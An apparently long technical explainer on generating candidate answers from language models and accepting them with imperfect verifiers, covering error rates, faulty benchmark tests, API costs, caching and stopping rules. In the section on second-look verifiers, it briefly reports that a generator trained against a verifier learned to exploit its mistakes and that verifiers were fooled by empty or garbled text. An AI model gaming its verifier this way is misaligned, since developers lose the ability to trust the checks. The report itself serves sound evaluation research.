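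Suppose the verifier recognises only "1/2" and the generator always writes "0.5". The verifier rejects every correct answer, so t = 0 for this question. More tries cannot help, and they can do harm by giving wrong answers more chances to pass. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and p = 0.3, twenty tries return an answer 13% of the time, and that answer is always wrong. A single unchecked answer would be right 30% of the time.

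The average value of t does not show this difference. Take a verifier with an average t of 0.5 and f = 0.01, with p = 0.3. If it rejects half of the correct answers to every question, increasing the cap from 5 to 20 raises the success rate from 55% to 92%. If it instead rejects every correct answer to half of the questions and none to the rest, the same change raises the success rate only from 41% to 49%. In this second case, with a cap of 20, the system abstains on 43% of questions and gets 8% wrong.

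Real verifiers fall somewhere in between. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean errors on all eight answers or none. Some of that correlation may reflect how hard each question was. They also cite a model-based verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. On a hard problem with p = 0.05, rejecting 49% of correct answers would raise the average number of tries needed to get an accepted correct answer from 20 to 39.

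When the verifier applies a fixed rule, retrying after it rejects a correct answer helps only if the generator expresses that answer differently. The easiest fix is often to specify the required format in the prompt. Models can also learn the format during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that started answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

### A strict verifier or a lenient one?

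Rejecting some right answers is reasonable if it catches more errors. When a verifier gives a score, raising the passing threshold rejects more wrong answers and more right ones. The table compares a lenient setting (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) with a strict one (t = 0.5, f = 0.01) at p = 0.3, assuming that false rejections are random.

| Setting | Cap | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
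| Lenient | 5 | 69% | 18% | 13% | 2.6 |
| Strict | 5 | 55% | 3% | 43% | 3.7 |
| Lenient | 20 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 2.9 |
| Strict | 20 | 92% | 4% | 3% | 6.2 |

The lenient setting gives more correct answers when few tries are allowed. Both settings give 78% correct answers at ten tries. Beyond that, the strict setting does better because the lenient one has reached its maximum accuracy. The better threshold therefore depends on how many tries the developer can allow.

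How strict the verifier should be also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, the strict setting is already slightly better at five tries, averaging 0.52 points per question against 0.51 for the looser setting.

### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true acceptance rate t on the vertical axis against the false acceptance rate f on the horizontal axis for every available threshold. The strictest threshold rejects everything and is at the bottom-left corner, while the most lenient accepts everything and is at the top-right corner. A useless verifier gives a diagonal line between these corners. The strict and lenient settings above could be two points on one curve.

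Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, as the second section explained. On the graph, t/f is the slope of a straight line from the bottom-left corner to the chosen point. It is 9 for the lenient setting and 50 for the strict one. As the threshold tightens, the point slides towards the corner, and t/f approaches the slope of the curve itself at that corner. If that slope is m, Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy on the question approaches

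mp/(mp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.3, a slope of 50 gives 96% accuracy and a slope of 9 gives 79%. The exception is when some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer. The curve then starts above the corner, and a strict enough threshold gives 100% accuracy with a finite average number of tries.

In this analysis there is no cap, and the system uses more computation by raising the threshold, so that each accepted answer takes more tries.

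### Why early gains do not predict later ones

At lenient thresholds, a verifier may reject only obvious errors and keep almost every correct answer. While t stays close to 1, accuracy is about p times the average number of tries, whichever verifier the developer uses. Two verifiers can therefore have the same accuracy for the same average number of tries at lenient thresholds but differ greatly at stricter ones.

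Suppose verifiers A and B, at a lenient threshold, both accept all correct answers and 29% of wrong ones. With p = 0.3, each takes two tries on average and returns a correct answer 60% of the time, so measurements at this threshold cannot distinguish them. The developer then tightens both thresholds until each verifier accepts half of the correct answers. A accepts 1% of wrong answers and reaches 96% accuracy in 6.4 tries on average. B accepts 10% of wrong answers and reaches only 68% accuracy, in 4.5 tries.

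Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any set of accuracy measurements up to some average number of tries, they can construct two verifiers that fit all the measurements, one ending at 0% accuracy and the other at 100%.

The range is narrower if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it gets steadily flatter from left to right. Loosening the threshold then always lets in a worse mix of answers than before, so accuracy cannot fall as the threshold tightens. But even if accuracy was rising at the last measurement, it could stop improving immediately or climb to 100%.

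Dorner and colleagues saw this kind of divergence on a question from GSM8K, where three larger Qwen3 models scored answers generated by Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy at first rose at the same rate with each verifier, then levelled off at different values. Across the whole GSM8K test set, with a cap of 25 tries, the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter verifiers also performed equally well with little compute and diverged as compute increased. The August 2026 revision keeps the conclusion about extrapolation but limits the claimed advantage over best-of-N to questions with a concave curve.

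Measuring the curve near the corner directly takes many labelled wrong answers, because a strict verifier accepts so few of them. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated the error rates of three reward models at fixed thresholds. They created wrong answers by altering numbers in correct math answers and adding bugs to correct code. The last two columns below apply the success formula to these rates, assuming p = 0.3 and random false rejection.

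| Reward model | Task | Correct rejected | Wrong accepted | Success, cap of 5 | Success, cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | School math | 39% | 2% | 62% | 92% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | School math | 32% | 22% | 51% | 57% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 23% | 53% | 38% | 38% |

AceMath gives the best calculated results, even with five tries. But its 2% rate is based on accepting only about 15 of 747 wrong answers. Given sampling error, the true rate could be from about 1.1% to 3.3%, which would put the accuracy ceiling between 96% and 89%. The 39% is also an average over all the questions, so we can't tell from it whether AceMath rejects every correct answer to some of them.

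### Correct programs that fail their tests

Unit tests usually have no threshold to lower, so a developer has to find and fix each faulty test. Brown and colleagues looked for such faults in CodeContests by running each problem's tests on the dataset's solutions labeled correct. On 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, at least one of these solutions failed.

They found two reasons why tests reject correct solutions. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests came from a program that altered existing test inputs, sometimes in ways that broke the problem's rules, such as supplying a zero where the problem requires a positive integer. Correct solutions can behave differently on these invalid inputs. A generator may still pass if it happens to produce the expected output, so extra tries can help, but partly through luck.

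The unreliable SWE-bench Lite tests mentioned in the third section sometimes reject even the official fix. Two of the issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. Their official fixes sort the items and always pass, but some of the model's fixes don't sort them and pass only on some runs.

Rerunning failed tests lets the verifier accept more correct programs, but also more wrong ones. Suppose a correct program passes each run with probability t = 0.5, a wrong one passes with probability f = 0.01, and the verdicts on separate runs are independent. Accepting any program that passes at least one of three runs raises t to 0.88 and f to 0.03. The system then needs fewer tries, but its answers are less reliable because the ratio t/f falls from 50 to 29.

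Tests can also reject nearly every valid solution to a problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a valid solution did not need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

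One problem asks for a code-diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A solution that works but uses another name fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour runs. Generating twenty more solutions would not help unless one happened to use that name.

A generator might also pass an overly strict check by recalling details that the task description does not explicitly require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require, and GPT-5.2's reasoning recalled it from the Django framework's release notes. Passing tests this strict may reflect familiarity with the original fix more than code quality.

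The engineers examined only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 35.5% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 49 problems, about 10% of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any problems outside the audit have the same fault.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. Overly strict tests are one of four main causes. Another is tests that cover too little and accept incomplete fixes, so the 30% is not a false rejection rate. OpenAI says the strict tests arose because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. A developer who bases tests on an existing implementation can easily make the same mistake.

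### Correct answers in an unexpected form

A common checker in mathematics is a rule-based matcher, which extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. These matchers are mainly used for training and benchmarks, but the same problem arises in selection whenever a verifier compares an answer with a value in a document or database.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular matchers on answers to problems from four math datasets. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. The rejection rate reached 22% on the most challenging dataset and exceeded 40% on general science questions. The matchers' rules can miss, for example, that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle.

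The matcher rejected more correct answers from stronger generators. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are harder to match. Upgrading the generator may therefore help less than expected, because the matcher discards some of the additional correct answers.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to recheck 226,000 answers that a matcher had marked wrong. Both models considered 38.5% of them correct. The team read 200 of those and agreed with the models on all but one.

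This figure is the share of rejected answers that were correct, which can differ greatly from the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that the matcher rejected. For example, if a generator is right 80% of the time and a matcher rejects 14% of correct answers and all wrong ones, then 36% of the rejected answers are correct. The two teams' findings are therefore compatible.

In *TinyV*, the most common cause of wrongly rejected answers was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared. The next was formatting, such as a missing space, followed by notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. A generator tends to write an answer the same way each time, so a strict verifier can easily reject every correct answer to a question.

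Xu and colleagues also measured how often this happened while they trained models on hard problems, with eight attempts at each. At one point early in training, the matcher accepted none of the attempts on 50% of the problems, while the language models accepted none on only 35%. A selection system using this matcher with a cap of eight would have rejected every correct answer on the 15% of problems that make up the difference. Some of those failures could be due to chance, since a single false rejection is enough when only one attempt is correct.

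### Answer normalisation

The simplest repair is to convert answers to a standard form before comparing them, such as by removing extra spaces and turning fractions into decimals. The details matter a lot. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it should have been able to handle.

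Looser rules can accept wrong answers. The same audit found a matcher that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would. Such a tolerance is harmless for a measured length, but not for an exact count.

The conversion can also introduce errors. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing a reference answer can change the mathematical expression, and that Math-Verify, a popular matcher, can still misjudge unusual formatting and problems with several answers.

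### A second look at rejected answers

Another repair is to send only the rejected answers to a second verifier. If the second verifier accepts a share t₂ of the correct answers it receives and a share f₂ of the wrong ones, the combined rates are

t + (1 − t)t₂ for correct answers, and f + (1 − f)f₂ for wrong ones

Both rates rise or stay the same. The second look can take little extra time. Xu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model for it, which added only 6% to their training time. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that the team did not report how many wrong answers this model accepts.

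Huang and colleagues report that when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rechecked answers a matcher had rejected, it accepted 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. About 17% of the rejected answers were correct, so it must also have accepted about 3% of the wrong ones.

Whether that trade is good depends on the type of false rejection. The table assumes a matcher that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, with p = 0.3 and a cap of 20. In the systematic case, the matcher rejects every correct answer to 14% of the questions and no correct answers to the others. The second verifier has the rates estimated above, and its errors are random.

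| False rejections by the matcher | Second look | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | After each rejection | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Random | Only if all 20 fail | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Systematic | None | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| Systematic | After each rejection | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Systematic | Only if all 20 fail | 95% | 5% | 0% |

If the false rejections are random, another try would usually have fixed them, and immediately rechecking each rejected answer with a second verifier mostly adds wrong answers. If they are systematic, the second verifier recovers correct answers to questions that the matcher could never have passed. Waiting until all the candidates have failed works well in both cases, because the second verifier is then used only on the questions that need it. However, the system has to keep the rejected candidates and use all 20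 tries first. The benefit would also be smaller if the second verifier had trouble with the same questions as the matcher.

A more accurate second verifier can still have serious weaknesses. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model for the second look, and it judged ordinary answers better than the original model did. But a generator trained with it learned to exploit its mistakes and averaged 55.6% on math benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for one trained with the original model. They also found that verifiers that write out their reasoning were easy to fool with empty characters or garbled text. Selection doesn't train the generator against the verifier, but a generator can still produce empty or garbled answers by accident. The system should discard those before the second look.

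## What do extra queries cost when the model API returns one answer at a time?

Most developers use a language model through an API (application programming interface), a service that receives a prompt, returns an answer and charges for the tokens in both. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return only one answer per call, so each additional candidate requires sending the whole prompt again. This can double the cost of getting five candidates. Checking each candidate before requesting another and reusing the stored prompt can together save more than resending the prompt costs, but the user waits longer.

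### What the APIs allow

OpenAI's older models accept a parameter, n, that sets the number of answers to return. Newer models reject any request that sets n, even to 1, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. Anthropic's endpoint for requests in OpenAI's format requires n to be exactly 1, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

Google's Gemini 2.5 models could return several candidate answers from one call when candidateCount was set above 1. A developer reported in *CandidateCount > 1 returns 400* that the same code worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but failed on three Gemini 3 models. Google lists the setting as unsupported in Gemini 3, and Google Cloud tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove any value above 1. The Gemini 2.5 models still run, but Google (2026) has limited them since September 18 to people who had already used them.

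Users have also lost most of their control over temperature. Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any value below 1, and Anthropic treats higher values as 1. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons first. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting, and Google plans to make later models return an error. A reply to a developer's complaint in *Massive Regression* recommends parallel calls at a higher temperature to replace multiple candidates, but raising the temperature no longer works on these models.

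Fixed temperatures do little harm to rejection-based selection, which only needs repeated calls to give different answers. But they rule out the useful variation of trying the most probable answer first, at temperature 0, and sampling others only if that one fails.

Some APIs have also stopped returning token probabilities. OpenAI doesn't provide them for GPT-6 models when reasoning is on, and Anthropic's OpenAI-format endpoint ignores requests for them. A reply to J_Kvt in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* says their absence from Gemini 3 is intended. Without these probabilities, a user cannot rank candidates by the probability the model gave them, as Devlin and colleagues did in *RobustFill*, or use the method of Shi, Bieber and Sutton to avoid drawing the same answer twice. Candidates from independent calls don't need ranking, because each is equally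 likely to be right before the check.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt has 4,000 tokens, each answer has 500, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. That ratio is common: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Some models have a different ratio. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's output costs about eight times as much as its input.

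If one input token costs one unit, the prompt costs 4,000 units and each answer costs 2,500.

five answers in one call = 4,000 + 5 × 2,500 = 16,500

five separate calls = 5 × (4,000 + 2,500) = 32,500

The first sum counts the input once and the output of every candidate. Google charges this way for models that can return several candidates, according to Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*.

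A system that checks each answer before requesting the next often stops early. The verifier in the running example accepts 34% of candidates, so with a cap of five calls, the system makes 2.57 calls on average. At 6,500 units per call, that costs about 16,700 units, almost the same as requesting five answers in one call. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, this is 17 cents per question, compared with 33 cents for five separate calls.

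### Paying less for a repeated prompt

When a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results that it uses to generate the answer. Prompt caching stores these results so that a later call starting with the same text can reuse them. Rejection-based selection is well suited to prompt caching because it sends the same prompt each time.

If a repeated prompt costs a tenth of the normal price, checking one answer at a time costs about 12,100 units on average. This includes an extra 1,000 units on the first call, because OpenAI (starting with GPT-5.6) and Anthropic (for its default storage time) charge 1.25 times the normal input price for tokens written to the cache. If storage were free, the average would be about 11,100 units.

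The table applies current prices, including those in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. The multiples are relative to the price of ordinary input.

| Model | Write to cache | Read from cache | Shortest prompt | Minimum storage time | Average cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.25× | 0.1× | 1,024 tokens | 30 minutes | 12,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.25× | 0.05× | 1,024 tokens | 30 minutes | 11,700 |
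| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.25× | 0.05× | 512 tokens | 5 minutes | 11,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25× | 0.025× | 512 tokens | 5 minutes | 11,600 |

The discount on reading barely affects the total because most of the remaining cost comes from writing the answers.

Gemini 4 models cache a prompt automatically only if the repeated part has at least 4,096 tokens, so the example's prompt is slightly too short. A developer could save money by adding 100 tokens of useful instructions. From January 12, 2027, Google will charge 1.25 times the input price for cache writes on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and later models, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

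Caching costs more than it saves if the first answer nearly always passes. Writing the prompt to the cache adds 25% of its normal price and each reuse saves 90%, so the system needs an average of at least 0.28 further calls per question to break even. In this example, caching saves money only if the verifier accepts fewer than about 78% of candidates. The calculation is different if many questions begin with the same long document, because one cache write then covers all of them.

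A slow verifier can also let the cached prompt expire. Anthropic measures the five-minute limit from the start of the last call that used the prompt, so it includes the time spent generating and checking the answer. If a test suite takes six minutes, the next call has to write the prompt to the cache again. Anthropic offers a one-hour limit instead, but charges twice the input price to write the prompt. Anthropic's OpenAI-format endpoint doesn't offer caching.

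### Hidden reasoning and the cost of checking

Before answering, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees. OpenAI counts these as output tokens. The next table adds 2,000 of them to every answer in the example and uses an assumed price of a tenth of the normal rate for reading cached prompts.

| Method | No reasoning | 2,000 reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
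| Five answers in one call | 16,500 | 66,500 |
| Five separate calls | 32,500 | 82,500 |
| One at a time | 16,700 | 42,500 |
| One at a time, with caching | 12,100 | 37,800 |

When the model reasons before answering, the prompt is a small part of the bill. Getting all five answers in one call would save only 19% compared with five separate calls, so losing the n parameter matters less. Stopping early saves much more because it avoids paying for the reasoning for answers the system would never check.

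The verifier also adds costs. Unit tests and proof checkers use no tokens, but a judge model has to read the prompt and the candidate. Suppose a judge has the same token prices as the generator, reads the same 4,000 tokens of context and replies with a ten-token verdict. With caching, the checks add about 7,000 units per question. If the generator doesn't use reasoning tokens, this raises the total from 12,100 to 19,100 units. If the judge also writes 1,000 reasoning tokens before each verdict, checking costs about 19,900 units, more than generating the answers.

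A cheaper judge almost eliminates this cost. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one-fortieth as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5 for prompts of this length, so using Haiku to check Opus's answers would add only about 500 units, even with the reasoning. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many wrong answers Haiku accepts.

The strict verifier from the previous section (t = 0.5, f = 0.01) also raises the cost of generation, from 12,100 units to about 15,200, because it needs 3.7 tries on average.

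### One at a time, all at once or in small batches

A system can shorten the wait by sending several calls at once. Suppose each call takes ten seconds, each check takes one second, and checks can run simultaneously. The following schedules all allow at most five calls, and their costs exclude reasoning and the verifier.

| Schedule | Average calls | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Average wait | Longest wait |
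|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.6 | 16,700 | 12,100 | 28 s | 55 s |
| Two, two, then one | 3.1 | 19,900 | 13,500 | 18 s | 33 s |
| Two, then three | 3.3 | 21,500 | 14,200 | 16 s | 22 s |
| Five at once | 5 | 32,500 | 19,100 | 11 s | 11 s |

Sending two calls and then three looks like a good compromise here. It cuts the average wait by 44% compared with checking one at a time and, with caching, costs 18% more. The success rate is 69% for every schedule if the system numbers the calls in advance and returns the lowest-numbered candidate that passes. Returning whichever finishes first would select short answers more often, and these may be right more or less often than long ones.

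The table's caching figures assume that the system sends one call, waits for its response to begin and then sends the rest of the batch, which adds a short delay. Anthropic's cache entry becomes available only after the first response has started, so five calls sent at the same moment would all miss it. If Anthropic also charged each call for writing the prompt to the cache, the total would be 37,500 units, more than with no caching.

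Another solution is to fill the cache in advance. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends sending a request with an output limit of zero tokens, which stores the prompt without generating anything. OpenAI has a similar option. Five simultaneous calls would then cost about 19,500 units if they all used the stored prompt. Some might not, because OpenAI keeps each entry on individual machines and may send some calls to other machines when traffic exceeds 15 requests per minute.

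Parallel calls also use up rate limits faster. The lowest tier that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra allows 5,000 requests and one million tokens per minute. If both input and output count, each call in the example uses 4,500 tokens, so the token limit allows about 222 calls per minute. That covers 86 questions if answers are requested and checked one at a time, but only 44 if each question gets five parallel calls. Caching does not raise either number, since OpenAI counts cached tokens in full.

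If the answer isn't urgent, a slower service can halve the price. OpenAI offers this for GPT-6 Astra through its Batch and Flex options, and Google has a deferred tier that aims to finish within 24 hours. Five separate calls at half price cost 16,250 units, which is still more than checking answers one at a time at full price with caching. Combining the two discounts may be impractical because five successive rounds with a 24-hour target could take five days.

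### Several answers in one reply

The system can prompt the model for a list of five answers, which works with any of these APIs. In the example, this costs 16,500 units, the same as five answers from the old n parameter. But the model writes all five before the system checks any of them, so the list costs more than requesting and checking answers one at a time with caching.

With these prices and this verifier, a list is cheaper than checking answers one at a time with caching when each answer is shorter than about 134 tokens. If each answer were a ten-token diagnosis, a list of five would cost 4,250 units, compared with about 5,800 for checking one at a time.

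A reasoning model may also generate its reasoning only once for the whole list. With 2,000 reasoning tokens in total, five 500-token answers cost 26,500 units, compared with 37,800 for separate reasoning with caching. But all five answers depend on the same reasoning, so one mistake in it can make every answer wrong.

Suppose the model misreads the question in 40% of its replies, and every answer in those replies is wrong. In the other 60%, each answer is right half the time. An answer picked at random is right 30% of the time, as in the running example. But a list of five answers from one call contains a right answer only 58% of the time, compared with 83% for five separate calls. With the same verifier, the system returns a right answer 52% of the time instead of 69%. If no answer on the list passes, requesting a second list in a new call raises the 52% to 66%, because the model gets another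 chance to read the question correctly.

In the medical experiment from the second section, Gemini's lists contained the right answer more often than its single answers were right. That result doesn't show how a list compares with making a separate call for each answer, which would also have found the right answer more often than a single call.

Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, prompts the model to write a probability beside each answer. In their creative writing tests, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting. A user can also request only answers below a chosen probability, which partly replaces the missing temperature setting. The user could use the written probabilities to decide which candidate to check first, but they are the model's own estimates and may be wrong.

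### Checking unfinished answers

People who run a model on their own computers can avoid most of these limits. They can process the prompt once and draw many answers from it, set the temperature and read the token probabilities. They can also pause the model partway through an answer, check the text so far and replace only the part that failed.

Suppose a 500-token answer has five equal parts, and the model gets each part right 79% of the time if the earlier parts are right. The whole answer is then right about 30% of the time. With a perfect verifier and no cap on attempts, getting a right answer takes 1,667 output tokens on average if the verifier checks only complete answers. It takes 636 if the verifier checks each part, because the model rewrites 100 tokens after a mistake instead of 500.

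The number of tokens saved grows quickly with the answer's length. For an answer with 20 such parts, checking each part would take about 2,500 tokens, compared with about 247,000 for checking complete answers.

This requires a verifier that can tell whether an unfinished answer could still become a correct one. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), Botta, Li and colleagues prove that such a verifier can make some otherwise intractable generation problems tractable. They also tested a method that erases the last few tokens after a rejection and tries again from there. It erases more than one token because the mistake may have occurred before the verifier detected it. When generating balanced brackets and test cases for Python code, the method was more accurate and efficient than the standard alternatives they tried, and its outputs were more varied.

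For many tasks, nobody has an exact test for unfinished answers. An incomplete program may not run, and an odd first step in a proof may turn out useful. Developers can train a model to judge partial answers, but its errors accumulate over the parts of an answer. If it accepts 90% of correct parts and 10% of wrong ones, about 97% of the accepted parts in the example are right. A 20-part answer would then be fully correct only about 55% of the time, if no later check catches earlier mistakes.

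Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues address this problem in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, also from 2025. Their algorithm, VGB, moves randomly through a tree of all possible partial answers. At each step it either extends the answer or removes the latest piece, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the verifier's scores. If the verifier overrates a bad beginning, low scores later make the algorithm more likely to back out of it. The researchers prove that this makes VGB more robust to verifier errors than standard methods that only extend the answer. It also outperformed the methods they compared it with on both artificial and real language tasks.

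An API user could imitate this by sending back the approved part of an answer as the start of the model's next reply. However, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and later models return an error if a request ends with text in the model's role. Users of those models can still divide the task itself, for example by requesting and checking one function of a program before asking for the next. Each stage needs another call, but the earlier text stays the same, so caching can reduce the cost of sending it again.

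## When should the system stop asking, and what should it do if nothing passes?

The system should stop when the next try would, on average, do more harm than good. With a mix of easy and hard questions, that can happen after only three tries, even if calls are free. This is because each rejection makes it more likely that the question is too hard for the generator. A stronger model or a person can then take over, but neither can correct a wrong answer that has already passed.

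### The value of another try

Let B be the benefit of returning a right answer, H the harm of returning a wrong one, and c the cost of one more call and check, all in the same units. Abstention counts as zero. The next candidate is right and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Another try is worthwhile only if

tpB > f(1 − p)H + c

In the running example (p = 0.3, t = 0.9, f = 0.1), with B = H = 1 and free calls, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.07, so each try gains 0.20 on average. If the developer knew p for each question, the system wouldn't need a cap. A rejection doesn't change p, so the tenth try would be worth as much as the first, and the system should either skip the question or keep trying until an answer passes.

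For a new question, p is unknown, and each rejection is evidence that it is low. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) points out that a stopping policy that adapts as the search develops needs a richer model than the fixed-cap formulas. The simplest such model has two kinds of question, as in the late-acceptance example, where p is 0.6 for half the questions and 0.02 for the rest.

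Suppose a correct answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, and calls are free. The expected value of a try is then the chance of returning a correct answer minus the chance of returning a wrong one, which is 0.54 − 0.04 = +0.50 on an easy question and 0.018 − 0.098 = −0.08 on a hard one. Each rejection roughly doubles the odds that the question is hard, because the check rejects 88% of answers to hard questions and 42% of answers to easy ones. Averaged over the questions still open, the expected value is +0.21 for the first try, +0.11 for the second, +0.03 for the third and −0.02 for the fourth, so the system should stop after three tries.

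The system should therefore stop after three tries, the cap given in the fifth section for a penalty of 1. If each call cost 3% of the value of a right answer, it should stop after two. If t is greater than f, each further rejection lowers the value of the next try, so the system should never continue past the first losing try in the hope of a better one.

Real questions vary more smoothly in difficulty. If their solve rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, *More Bang for the Buck* shows that the average chance of success after n failures is

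α/(α + β + n)

The average solve rate of 27% and unevenness of 0.48 given in the second section for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH correspond to α ≈ 0.29 and β ≈ 0.79. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 27% on the first attempt, 14% after one failure, just under 5% after five and 2.6% after ten. With a perfect verifier and a call that costs 5% of the value of a right answer, the system should stop after five failures. A developer needs results on similar questions to estimate α and β, and the rule will stop too early if the new questions are easier than those and too late if they are harder.

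### Stopping rules for scored answers

A verifier that gives scores allows a different kind of search, in which the system keeps its best answer so far while looking for a better one. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this problem in the 1970s as "Pandora's box". Each box costs c to open and contains a random reward, and the searcher may stop at any time and keep the largest reward found. For identical boxes, the best policy is to stop once a reward reaches a threshold τ, which satisfies

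average of max(reward − τ, 0) = c

At the threshold τ, the expected improvement from opening one more box equals the cost of opening it. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each box costs 0.02, then (1 − τ)²/2 = 0.02, so τ is 0.8 and the searcher opens five boxes on average.

Weitzman's rule requires knowing the reward distribution, but a language model's scores vary greatly from prompt to prompt. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) estimate the distribution from the answers drawn so far, calculate a cautious upper estimate of τ, and stop when the best score exceeds it. On 200 prompts, with four generators and two reward models, their method matched the quality of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer answers. The reduction was largest when they set a high quality target.

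*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian version. It assumes that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. The system draws three answers to estimate both, then updates the estimates after every further draw. It stops when the expected improvement in the best score is no longer worth the price of another call. This happens early if the scores are all similar or if one answer already stands out.

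They compared this with best-of-32 on three sets of maths problems, using the same reward model for both.

| Generator | One answer | Best of 32 | BEACON | Answers drawn by BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

BEACON drew between 51% and 84% fewer answers and lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Choosing a smaller N would achieve some of that reduction, but Wan and colleagues found that BEACON was more accurate than best-of-N when both drew the same number of answers on average. Drawing answers in batches of four instead of one at a time made BEACON 2.3 times as fast and raised the average number of answers drawn from the smallest generator from 15.8 to 17.2.

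With a pass-or-fail check, the system has no best answer so far to keep, so it only has to decide when to give up. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the verifier is perfect, Weitzman's rule reduces to continuing while p > c. This is the rule from the start of this section with B = 1 and no errors.

Both methods for scored answers count a high score as a benefit even if the answer is wrong. The rule for pass-or-fail checks includes the harm of accepting a wrong answer, so stopping can be the better choice under that rule even when calls are free.

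### Many questions, one budget

When many questions share a fixed number of calls, the system can respond to a rejection by trying a different question. *More Bang for the Buck* calls this Reset-and-Discard. The system tries every question once, removes those with an accepted answer, and repeats with the rest until the calls run out. A question that has failed fewer times is more likely to succeed on the next try, so going in rounds is the best policy if nothing else distinguishes the questions.

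The researchers compared working in rounds with working on each question until it was solved. Llama-3.1-8B attempted 1,319 school maths problems with an average budget of one call per problem. It solved 81% in a single round, but only 34% when it finished each problem before starting the next. On 266 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite, solving 25% took 922 attempts in rounds and 16,165 when working on each issue until it was solved. The alternative is easy to beat, however, because it has no cap and can use thousands of attempts on one hopeless issue. A cap of five attempts would avoid most of that waste.

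They also simulated faulty verifiers on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. The table gives the share of problems for which the system accepted a correct program.

| False acceptance and false rejection rates | One call per problem: one by one | One call per problem: in rounds | Five calls per problem: one by one | Five calls per problem: in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% each | 9% | 64% | 40% | 88% |
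| 2% each | 16% | 62% | 68% | 87% |
| 5% each | 22% | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| 8% each | 26% | 59% | 81% | 82% |

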